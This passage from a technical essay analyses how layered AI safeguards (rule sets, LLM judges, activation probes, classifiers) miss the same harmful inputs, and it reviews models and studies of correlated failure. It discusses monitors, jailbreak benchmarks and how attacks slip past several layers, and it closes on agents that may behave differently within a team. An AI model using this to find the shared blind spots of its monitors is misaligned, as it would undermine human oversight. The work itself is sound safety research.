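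The coefficient of 0.15 is less cautious than it sounds. In this version of the Frank formula, it is neither phi nor Kendall's tau but a setting between −1 and 1 that the formula converts into its parameter. At failure probabilities this small, it raises the chance of the joint failure by only about 12% over independence. Read as a phi, 0.15 would make the same joint failure more than a thousand times as likely and move the top of the second row to about 5.2. (Working through the Frank formula directly gives 3.501 for that entry instead of 3.504, a difference with no practical effect.)

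### An interpolation formula for AI safeguards

A family assumption can also arrive without the name. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and estimates how often an attack spread over several messages would get past four of the layers. The estimated miss rates are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, whose product is 0.045%. Patil recognises that the layers may fail together and allows for it with a correlation factor ρ between 0 and 1:

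joint failure rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

At ρ = 0 the formula gives the independent value, and at ρ = 1 it gives the miss rate of the worst layer. If "worst" means the layer that misses most, the value at ρ = 1 is impossible, because the joint rate can't exceed the smallest miss rate, 5%. The correct endpoint for total overlap is therefore 5%. With the largest miss rate, 30%, as the endpoint, the formula passes 5% when ρ is about 0.72.

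| ρ | Published figure | Formula with 30% as the endpoint | Formula with 5% as the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The published figures don't follow from the formula under either reading, and the last one is above the 5% ceiling. They are too pessimistic, which is better than being too optimistic, but they can't be used to check the formula.

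With the smallest miss rate as its endpoint, the formula is at least a valid copula for two safeguards. It is the Marshall–Olkin copula with equal parameters, which Lebedev describes, and its Kendall's tau is ρ / (2 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to the tau of 1/3 used above. At miss rates of 1% each, it gives a joint failure rate of 0.10%, between the Gumbel and Gaussian figures. It has no lower tail dependence unless ρ is exactly 1. The interpolation is therefore a fifth family, and its shape needs as much justification as those of the other four.

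The usual justification for that copula doesn't support applying it directly to failure probabilities. Lebedev's example is a machine with two components. One kind of shock destroys the first, another destroys the second, and a third destroys both. The formula gives the chance that both components are still working, and the reversed formula gives the chance that both have failed. With ρ at 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure for each component, the shared shock causes about half of each component's failures, and both fail about 0.50% of the time. Putting the failure probabilities straight into the interpolation gives 0.10%, a fifth of that.

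Patil calls the interpolation heuristic and says that ρ needs to be measured empirically. The paper's simulation provides enough data for a rough estimate, since it reports detection rates for each layer and for the combination. Solving the formula for ρ, with the smallest miss rate as the endpoint, gives about 0.35 for 40 direct attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, about 0.6 for 20 attacks that used encoded text, and about 0.95 for the 416 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. In HarmBench, the layer that analyses meaning missed 121 requests, and the other layers caught one of them. Of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, that layer missed 53 and the others caught none of them, so ρ is 1.

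This overlap comes partly from the simulation's design, because the simulated anomaly detector relies largely on the meaning-based layer's scores. The first two samples are also small. Even so, the two benchmark values are well above the 0.7 that Patil labels pessimistic. On HarmBench the choice of ρ has little effect on the joint failure rate, because one of the other layers misses every request and another misses 83%, so the product of the miss rates is already about 24%. With the ρ of 0.35 from the direct attacks, the joint rate would be about 26%, against 29% in the simulation.

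## Why would different safeguards miss the same inputs?

An analyst who assumes that failures are positively related needs to explain how the misses occur. Software engineers developed the standard explanation in the 1980s while studying N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and a majority vote masks the mistakes of any one version. The method promised very high reliability, provided that the versions failed independently.

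An input's difficulty is how likely safeguards of a given kind are to miss it. If some inputs are harder than others, a miss by one safeguard is evidence that the input is hard, and a hard input is more likely to get past the next safeguard too. Safeguards can therefore miss the same inputs without influencing each other.

### Two safeguards from the same process

Suppose a company could rebuild its classifier many times, each time with fresh data and a new training run. The difficulty of a request x, written θ(x), is the share of those classifiers that would miss it. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defined θ(x) similarly for programs, as the share of a population of programmers whose programs fail on input x.

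Now pick two of the classifiers at random. Each misses request x with probability θ(x). Because the picks are separate, both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives:

miss rate of one classifier = average of θ(x)

joint failure rate = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. A variance is never negative, so the joint failure rate is at least the product of the miss rates. The two are equal only if every request that occurs is equally difficult. For three classifiers, the joint rate is the average of θ(x)³, which is at least the cube of the miss rate.

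The excess depends on how much difficulty varies, and it can be large even if no request is very difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. Their figures imply that two programs fail together about 145 times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

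If the first safeguard misses a request, the chance that the second also misses it is therefore the miss rate plus the ratio of the variance to the miss rate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. The easiest input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time, so the second program fails in 64% of the cases where the first does.

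The theorem is about the average over pairs of programs. Two particular programs from the same population may fail on entirely different inputs, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to a fair coin landing heads twice. The theorem therefore gives a deployer with one particular pair of classifiers good reason to doubt that their failures are independent, but it doesn't guarantee that this pair's joint failure rate is above the product of their individual failure rates.

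### Two safeguards from different processes

A classifier and a human reviewer don't come from the same process, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Let a(x) be the difficulty of request x for safeguards of the first kind and b(x) its difficulty for safeguards of the second kind. If the two safeguards fail independently on any given request, they both miss x with probability a(x)b(x), and the average over requests is:

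joint failure rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

If a and b are the same function, the covariance is the variance and the earlier result holds. Otherwise, the covariance can be negative, which makes the joint failure rate lower than the product of the individual failure rates.

Suppose harmful requests come in two equally common attack classes, and two safeguards fail independently within each class. Each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests overall, so if their failures were also independent across all harmful requests, the joint failure rate would be 1%.

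| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak class: first safeguard misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Same weak class: second safeguard misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Same weak class: both miss | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| Opposite weak classes: first safeguard misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Opposite weak classes: second safeguard misses | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Opposite weak classes: both miss | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

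In each class, a safeguard's miss rate is 9 percentage points above or below its average. The covariance is therefore 0.09², or 0.81 percentage points, if both safeguards are weak in the same class, and −0.81 percentage points if they are weak in opposite classes. The joint failure rate is almost ten times higher in the first case than in the second.

The model partly supports mixing methods. Since (a − b)² is never negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b². A mixed pair therefore does at least as well, on average, as the mean of the two unmixed pairs. But it can do worse than the better unmixed pair. If one method misses 1% of every class and the other misses 19%, the mixed pair jointly misses 0.19%, while two safeguards built by the better method jointly miss 0.01%.

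If the covariance were negative, a deployer could use the product of the safeguards' failure probabilities as an upper bound, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that claim in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one set and negative in the other. However, the experiment with the negative result was contrived, and the estimate needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. Few deployers will ever have that many versions of a safeguard to compare.

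### What the argument needs

Like the earlier argument for association, the argument for positive dependence requires that the safeguards fail independently once the input is fixed, and that an input harder for one is never easier for the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, states the second premise for a model that writes code and another that checks it for flaws. If neither model's failure rate ever falls as some hidden difficulty rises, the covariance of their failure rates is zero or more. Of two inputs drawn at random, the harder one is at least as likely to make each model fail, so the differences in the two models' failure rates never have opposite signs. The product of those differences is therefore never negative, and its average is twice the covariance.

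The second premise fails when safeguards have specialised coverage. A set of text-matching rules misses anything its writers didn't anticipate, however blatant, while a language model may miss a subtle request that contains a command on the rules' list, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. The premise is more plausible for two language-model judges, but even there Yang could attribute only 32% to 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

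The first premise is trivially true of two classifiers that are already built, with fixed weights and cut-offs. Each gives the same verdict on the same request every time, so its chance of missing that request is either 0 or 1. The two are therefore independent given the exact input, and the covariance formula only restates how much their misses overlap. The premise is a substantive assumption only if something remains random once the input is fixed, such as which classifier the training process produced, or if "the input" means a class of requests.

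Training one safeguard on another's misses violates the premise. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of every attack class, independently. The developer then adds the first safeguard's misses to the second's training data. The second now misses only 2% of such requests but still misses 10% of the rest. The joint failure rate drops from 1% to 0.2%, well below the new product of their individual miss rates, 0.92%, although neither safeguard has a weak class. If the developer instead trains the second safeguard to reproduce the first one's verdicts, it copies the misses too, and the joint failure rate can approach 10% even if every request is equally difficult. The joint failure rate can therefore exceed the product of the individual rates by more than the variance of difficulty.

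Running the same tests on two safeguards can also make their misses overlap, though less obviously. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose the same two safeguards each miss 10% of everything, and a team then fixes misses in half of the attack classes. The miss rate there drops to 1%, and each safeguard's overall miss rate drops to 5.5%. If both safeguards went through the same tests, both still miss 10% in the same half, and the joint failure rate is 0.5%. If their tests covered opposite halves, it is 0.1%.

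In many stacks, a later safeguard sees only what got past an earlier one, so its logged miss rate can differ from its miss rate over all requests. For the second safeguard in the table, the rate over all requests is 10%. If the two safeguards share a weak class, 95% of the requests that get past the first belong to that class, and the second misses 18.1% of the requests it sees. If their weak classes are opposite, it misses 1.9%. The logged figure is a conditional rate, which already reflects the dependence. An analyst who multiplied it by the first safeguard's miss rate and then raised the result to allow for positive dependence would count the dependence twice.

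The order of the safeguards can also violate conditional independence. In Ghanem's example, a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, so their chance of missing a flaw depends on that verdict as well as on the flaw. A reviewer who trusts the machine will share more of its misses than difficulty alone would cause. A reviewer who knows which kinds of flaws the machine tends to miss, and looks for those first, may share fewer.

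### Pooling attack classes

Quantities that are independent within every class are usually correlated in the mixed population, as Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, point out. Their general formula allows for dependence within classes as well. With a finite number of attack classes, it becomes:

joint failure rate = sum over classes of (class's share of requests) × C(a, b)

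In this formula, a and b are the two miss rates within a class, and C is the copula within that class. Pooled data show only the total, in which effects between classes and within classes can cancel. This happens in the earlier example of opposite weak classes if, within each class, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses. Both safeguards then miss the same 1% of each class, so the pooled joint failure rate is 1%, which equals the product of the overall miss rates. The failure correlation across the whole population is therefore 0, even though the overlap within each class is as large as possible.

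In the same example, the Fréchet bounds also apply within each class, and the upper bound on joint failure is 1% in each. The joint failure rate for the whole population therefore can't exceed 1%, whereas the overall miss rates allow anything up to 10%. Separate miss rates by class can thus lower the worst case without any assumption about dependence, but only if the stronger safeguard isn't the same in every class. If both safeguards are weak on the same class, the upper bounds are 1% and 19%, which average to the original 10%.

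An analyst might instead try to remove the effect of difficulty statistically and measure the remaining dependence. The usual tool, partial correlation, subtracts the straight-line effect of a measured feature from both scores. Justus and Vieira give an example in which this removes none of the dependence. Two quantities each depend on the square of a normally distributed feature plus independent noise. They are independent given the feature, yet when the noise has the same variance as the feature, their partial correlation is still 2/3. Safeguards could behave this way if very short and very long requests were both hard for them. Comparing the safeguards within narrow bands of length would avoid the problem.

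Changing the mix of classes changes the dependence, even if the safeguards and their miss rates within each class stay the same. For the two safeguards with a common weak class:

| Share of requests in the weak class | Miss rate of each safeguard | Joint failure rate | Joint rate divided by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.37% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.81% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 17.2% | 3.25% | 1.1 |

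A change in the requests alone can also reverse the sign of the dependence. Suppose a tenth of the requests sent to the pair with opposite weak classes come to use a new encoding that each safeguard independently misses half the time, and the old classes share the rest equally. The joint failure rate rises from 0.19% to 2.7%, while the product of the miss rates rises only from 1% to 2%, so the dependence goes from clearly negative to positive.

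If the same classes of input are harder for both safeguards, the deployer learns only that their failures are positively correlated. Lowering the worst-case joint failure rate also requires a ceiling on how hard any class can be. If the safeguards fail independently within each class, and the second safeguard misses at most a share m of the inputs in any class, the joint failure rate is at most m times the first safeguard's miss rate. In the running example, a ceiling of 20% on refusal training's miss rate in every class would keep its joint failure rate with the classifier at or below 1%. But the ceiling has to hold for classes that nobody has tested, and a single trick that nearly always gets past refusal training would exceed it.

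### Programs written by people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each version, so that a common set wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

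Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so we would expect if their failures were independent. Failures shared by three or more programs are even more relevant to a stack of several safeguards. These occurred on 704 inputs, whereas we would expect fewer than one if programs with the same individual failure rates failed independently.

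Pairs of versions differed widely in how many failures they shared. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. Their joint failure rate therefore equals the upper Fréchet bound, even though different people wrote them on opposite sides of the country. Other pairs shared no failures, but in most of those pairs failures were so rare that independence would also predict none.

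About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and handled only one of those cases. But programs that shared a fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs.

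Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others, which is also Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual faults first and leave the common ones. Their experiment rules out independence but does not distinguish between these two explanations. The second would also apply to safeguards, since a developer who fixes whatever is easy to find will leave the requests that are hard for everyone to find.

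### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 admission tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language helped little. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of this overlap came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

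When a study uses only one specification, a single hard clause can dominate the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) instead used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the study compared the number of tests that both programs in each pair failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests.

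On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 71.8% did. Failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, and the style of prompt made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much dependence between failures reduces the benefit of letting programs vote. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from one model, those figures fell to 27% and 24%. No combination of models beat the best single model, because two weak programs can outvote a strong one. That last result doesn't carry over to a stack where any safeguard can block a request, since adding a safeguard there never raises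 the joint failure rate.

The comparison treats all tests on a problem as equally hard, apart from the split between ordinary tests and edge cases. The excess overlap therefore includes the effect of varying difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, and the effect of anything else the models have in common. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand to look for causes. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. A low overlap in observed failures can therefore hide a shared weakness that other inputs would expose.

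The study probably understates how much overlap a mixed population would show. It left out problems that nearly every program got right or wrong, and it compared failures within one problem at a time, so the result doesn't reflect differences in difficulty between problems. However, all these programs attempted the same task from the same description. Two classifiers trained to detect the same harms are in a similar position, but the comparison is much weaker for a classifier and a human reviewer, whose difficulty functions may have little in common.

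## Which assumptions hold for learned classifiers and model judges?

Programs written from one specification tend to fail on the same inputs, and safeguards that learn from similar data could too. The best measurements are for model judges, which are language models prompted to give a verdict on an input. Studies of classifiers trained to detect harm rarely report how often two safeguards miss the same input. The results for judges support assuming that failures are positively correlated and, on the populations tested, that phi lies within a range. They don't establish that any pair of safeguards fails independently, even when the two work in very different ways.

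### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang collected 1,119 proposed actions of an AI agent, including the 560 mentioned earlier that should be blocked. Besides the text-matching rules, the study tested four model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each judge saw an action's type, tool, content and parameters but not its written description, which often named the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so the results don't cover an adaptive attacker.

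An escalation to a person counts as a miss in this table, as in the running example, but as a catch in most of the figures from this study in earlier sections.

| | Rules with a judge (4 pairs) | Two judges (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses out of 560 | 7 to 14 | 27 to 53 |
| Phi | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Phi as a share of its maximum | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Pairs that differ significantly from independence | 0 | 6 |

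Yang also compared adding the rules to three judges with adding the fourth judge. Summed over the four possible choices of three judges, the rules caught 86 actions that the three had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

A safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any three judges had missed together. On the collection of cloud-related actions, each judge had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules caught. The rules' joint misses with each judge therefore stayed the same, while phi rose for all four rule-judge pairs. An analyst who held phi fixed would have wrongly predicted fewer joint misses.

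### Counting equivalent layers

Yang summarises a stack by its number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent safeguards, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the miss rates:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two judges that each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2% count as about 1.3 independent judges. If they failed independently, they would jointly miss 1.1% and count as 2.

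Total overlap gives a count of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest miss rate, so the count has a floor:

lowest n = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For safeguards that miss 1% and 50%, the count is 1.74, close to two full layers, even if the weaker safeguard catches nothing the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports this minimum, the floor, next to each count. With escalations counted as misses, two judges count as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules and one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09 layers, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09.

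Yang also rescales the count so that total overlap is 0 and independence is 1. The judge pairs then score 0.08 to 0.33 and the rule pairs 0.86 to 1.10. This rescaled count is algebraically equal to 1 − ρ in the interpolation formula that Patil used, with the smallest miss rate as its endpoint. For observed data, it is just the joint miss rate on another scale, but applying it to other miss rates requires assuming that the formula holds. If both miss rates fall to 1% for the two judges above, the predicted joint rate is 0.23% with the rescaled count held fixed and 0.44% with phi held fixed.

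### A positive sign for pairs of judges

Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the dependence. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and ran it on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its phi with each of the other four judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, within the range for pairs of the original four.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same on a different task. Nine models from seven companies each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Phi was positive for all 36 pairs of models, and the three highest values were all for pairs from different companies. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

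A different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, on 92 items that a non-chat decision model got wrong, three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, against 27.5% expected under independence.

Larger studies of language models that aren't acting as judges support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Those baselines are low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but that doesn't explain why agreement rises with accuracy, as mentioned earlier. The rise remained after the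 researchers controlled for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to phi. It takes the chance that two models give the same answer, whether right or wrong, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

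For two safeguards that give only yes-or-no verdicts and have equal miss rates, this equals phi. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine judges marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the effect persisted after controlling for the marked models' accuracy. A deployer should therefore be wary of using a judge to check the outputs of a closely related model.

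All this is good evidence that two general-purpose language models prompted to judge the same inputs will have positively dependent errors. It is weaker evidence about a small classifier trained for one kind of harm, and it does not establish whether the dependence is positive when one safeguard is a set of rules. Even where the dependence is known to be positive, that knowledge only raises the lower bound on joint failure.

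Researchers don't agree on how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty. Yang scored each action by how many safeguards outside the pair missed it, then estimated how much of the excess joint failure this score explained. When the score used only the other two judges, it explained 54% or 62%, depending on how escalations were counted. Adding the rules lowered this to 32% or 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor measure of what judges find hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in majority-vote accuracy on the main dataset. People may disagree about different items from the ones that confuse models. The unexplained part doesn't prove in either study that the models share a specific flaw.

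### A range for phi

Several research groups have now measured correlations between judges' errors.

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of responses.
- *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on labels for online shopping.
- Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested three small judges on false factual claims.

| Study | Errors counted | Phi between judges |
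|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | All errors | 0.21 on average |
| *SynthAVE* | All errors | 0.36 on average (0.53 within a model family, 0.34 across families) |
| Kohli | All errors | 0.16 to 0.60, 0.39 on average |
| Zhou and Lin | Misses only | 0.26 to 0.40 on average, for three kinds of altered claim |
| Yang | Misses only | 0.33 to 0.60 |

Only the last two rows measure what a deployer needs. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, and two judges are wrong on 10% of each half. They miss exactly the same harmful requests, but their false alarms are independent. Phi is then 0.5 over all errors but 1 over misses.

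The range also depends on the population it was measured on. Zhou and Lin ran the same three judges on eight kinds of false claim. Average phi was about 0.39 for claims with an altered number and 0.08 for claims that contradicted themselves. A deployer who had tested only self-contradictions would have badly underestimated the overlap for other kinds of false claim.

Changing the judges' input can matter more than changing the judges. When Zhou and Lin gave the judges a trusted reference for each claim, phi fell to about zero for claims with altered numbers and claims with altered names, and no false claim in either group got past all three judges. These cases were easy because the reference directly contradicted each claim. Among 190 false scientific claims, the number missed by all three judges fell from 10 to zero, but phi was still 0.25 or 0.11, depending on the reference. By the 3/n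 rule, zero joint misses in 190 claims is consistent with a joint miss rate of up to about 1.6%.

Yang's data give some support for keeping a range for phi when the models change but the inputs don't. A second collection used a fixed version of each Anthropic judge, which for one judge meant an older model. That judge's misses fell from 107 to 31, but the range of phi across all judge pairs barely changed, from 0.33–0.60 to 0.34–0.58. This evidence comes from only one set of actions and one style of prompt.

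Even a range that carried over perfectly would help only modestly. If two judges miss 5% and 10% of harmful requests and phi is at most 0.6, they jointly miss at most 4.4%, compared with 5% from the miss rates alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed note a further problem, that nobody can assess correlated failure for a safeguard that the available attacks hardly ever defeat.

Some of these studies convert the average phi into a number of "effective votes". For k judges, the formula is k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi), which gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. This number measures how much information the average of the votes contains, so it suits a majority vote but doesn't predict joint failure. If 2.2 independent judges had the panel's typical error rate of 32%, they would all be wrong on about 8.6% of items, but the nine real judges were all wrong on 5.1%. Yang's layer count for the same panel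 would be about 2.6.

### Score correlations and activation probes

Correlations between raw scores are easier to find than joint miss counts but much less useful. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the scores of 13 judges had average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 on three datasets of model responses. Those datasets mix good and bad responses, which inflates the correlations.

The most relevant evidence on trained classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared a linear probe with external classifiers. The probe is a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the internal activations of the model it protects. An external classifier is a separate language model fine-tuned to detect harmful exchanges. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the Spearman correlation between the probe and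 an external classifier was lower than that between two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with that of a small external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two external classifiers.

The second finding is stronger because it concerns attacks that got through. It suggests that the probe uses signals that the external classifiers miss, even though all of them learned from much the same data. The rank correlation alone would prove almost nothing about joint failure. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, and for two safeguards with that miss rate, any Spearman's rho from −0.91 to 0.9999 is compatible with both no overlap and total overlap in the attacks they miss.

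The success rate of the averaged score isn't a joint miss rate either. Two scores can each fall just short of their own cut-offs while their average exceeds the cut-off for the combination.

The joint failure bounds don't apply to two designs in which a single miss can let harm through. In the production version of Anthropic's system, the probe screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the external classifier, so a miss by the probe is enough. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, which uses the probe's result when its score is extreme and a language model's in the remaining 8% of cases. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. Both designs save a great deal of computation, and more overlap between the two parts' misses can even be an advantage.

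### A family for panels of similar judges

The beta-binomial model does surprisingly well. It is a version of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which each input's difficulty is drawn from a beta distribution and the judges then fail independently on that input. Its only parameters are the average miss rate and r, the correlation between any two judges.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) fitted this model to juries whose votes all came from a single language model. The fitted model predicted the accuracy of their majority votes to within 2 percentage points, while assuming independence gave typical errors of 8 to 9 points.

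Majority votes mostly test the middle of the distribution, whereas a deployer cares about the cases in which everyone fails. The model has a formula for those too. With average miss rate m, let s = (1 − r)/r and a = m × s. The chance that all k judges miss is then:

a/s × (a + 1)/(s + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(s + k − 1)

The table applies this formula to published results. The two predictions for Zhou and Lin's judges are approximate because the miss rates used are geometric means, calculated from the joint rate expected under independence.

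| Judges | Average miss or error rate | Correlation | Predicted share that all get wrong | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, four judges | 13% | 0.44 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Kohli, nine judges | 32% | 0.39 | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Zhou and Lin, three judges, altered numbers | 37% | 0.39 | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| Zhou and Lin, three judges, altered names | 12% | 0.39 | 3.5% | 3.1% |

Every prediction is well within sampling error, so the beta-binomial is a reasonable choice for estimating how often a small panel of similar judges all fail when a study reports the correlations but not the joint count. But the table doesn't test the formula where safeguards rarely fail, because every average miss rate in it is above 10%. It also doesn't show how well the formula would predict failures on new items, because the correlation in each row comes from the same items as the joint count.

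The formula also works poorly for larger or more varied stacks. It gives every pair the same correlation, which is plainly wrong for a stack that combines Yang's rules and judges. The other families Chen tested on 67 models predicted too few questions that every model got wrong.

### Independence between rules and judges

Independence is most plausible between the rules and the judges, since matching text against a list has little in common with asking a language model for a verdict. Yang's estimates of phi for these pairs are all close to zero. But an estimate near zero can result from too little data rather than true independence, so Yang also ran equivalence tests.

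Yang used an equivalence test, which accepts near-independence only if the data rule out a substantial dependence, whereas an ordinary test assumes independence until the data contradict it. Yang decided in advance that near-independence meant an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence. None of the four pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. With escalations counted as catches, three of the pairs couldn't have passed even with an estimated odds ratio of exactly 1, because there were too few joint misses.

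A looser test, which required phi to be between −0.3 and 0.3, couldn't rule out strong dependence. All four rule pairs passed it, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Those judges missed 1.4% and 17% of the dangerous actions, so their phi couldn't have exceeded about 0.27 even if the second judge had missed every action the first one missed. Yang had included the judge pairs as a check on the test, and rejected the test when one of them passed.

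The near-zero correlations also depend on mixing three collections of actions. For each pair, Yang calculated one odds ratio across all 560 dangerous actions and another that compares actions only within the same collection. These figures count escalations as catches.

| Rules paired with | Odds ratio, all actions together | Odds ratio within collections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge | 2.19 | 3.96 |
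| Anthropic Haiku | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.86 | 2.18 |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 0.72 | 1.74 |

None of the figures in the last column is significantly above 1, but all four are higher than the pooled figures, and two pairs change from slightly negative to positive dependence. This happens when the rules and the judges are weak on different collections, as in the earlier example of opposite weak classes. A deployer whose agent does only one kind of work might therefore see more overlap than there is in the pooled data.

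Yang found a pattern in the same direction on another team's data, running the rules and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets and counting a warning alone as a miss. Every safeguard missed most of the snippets. On the rescaled layer count, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, about halfway between total overlap and independence, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with judges than judges did with each other, but multiplying the miss rates no longer gave a good approximation of the joint miss rate. Most of the rule-judge pairs' overlap beyond independence disappeared when Yang compared snippets of similar difficulty. Difficulty therefore helps explain the overlap, but the same number of snippets still got past both safeguards.

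A deployer doesn't need independence to benefit from the rules. In the original data, with escalations counted as catches, the rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, Opus missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 7 out of 560. The exact 95% interval for their joint miss rate has an upper limit of about 2.6%, which is about a quarter of the 10.5% maximum that the individual miss rates allow. If this pair had passed the equivalence test, an odds ratio of at most 2 would have implied a joint rate of at most 2.3% at those miss rates, so the count alone gives nearly as low a limit. The limit from the count applies only to actions drawn from the same mix.

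### When agents share the work

Every bound so far assumes that a safeguard's miss rate stays the same when other safeguards are present. This assumption is safe for a fixed classifier that scores each request separately, but less safe for AI agents that know they are part of a team.

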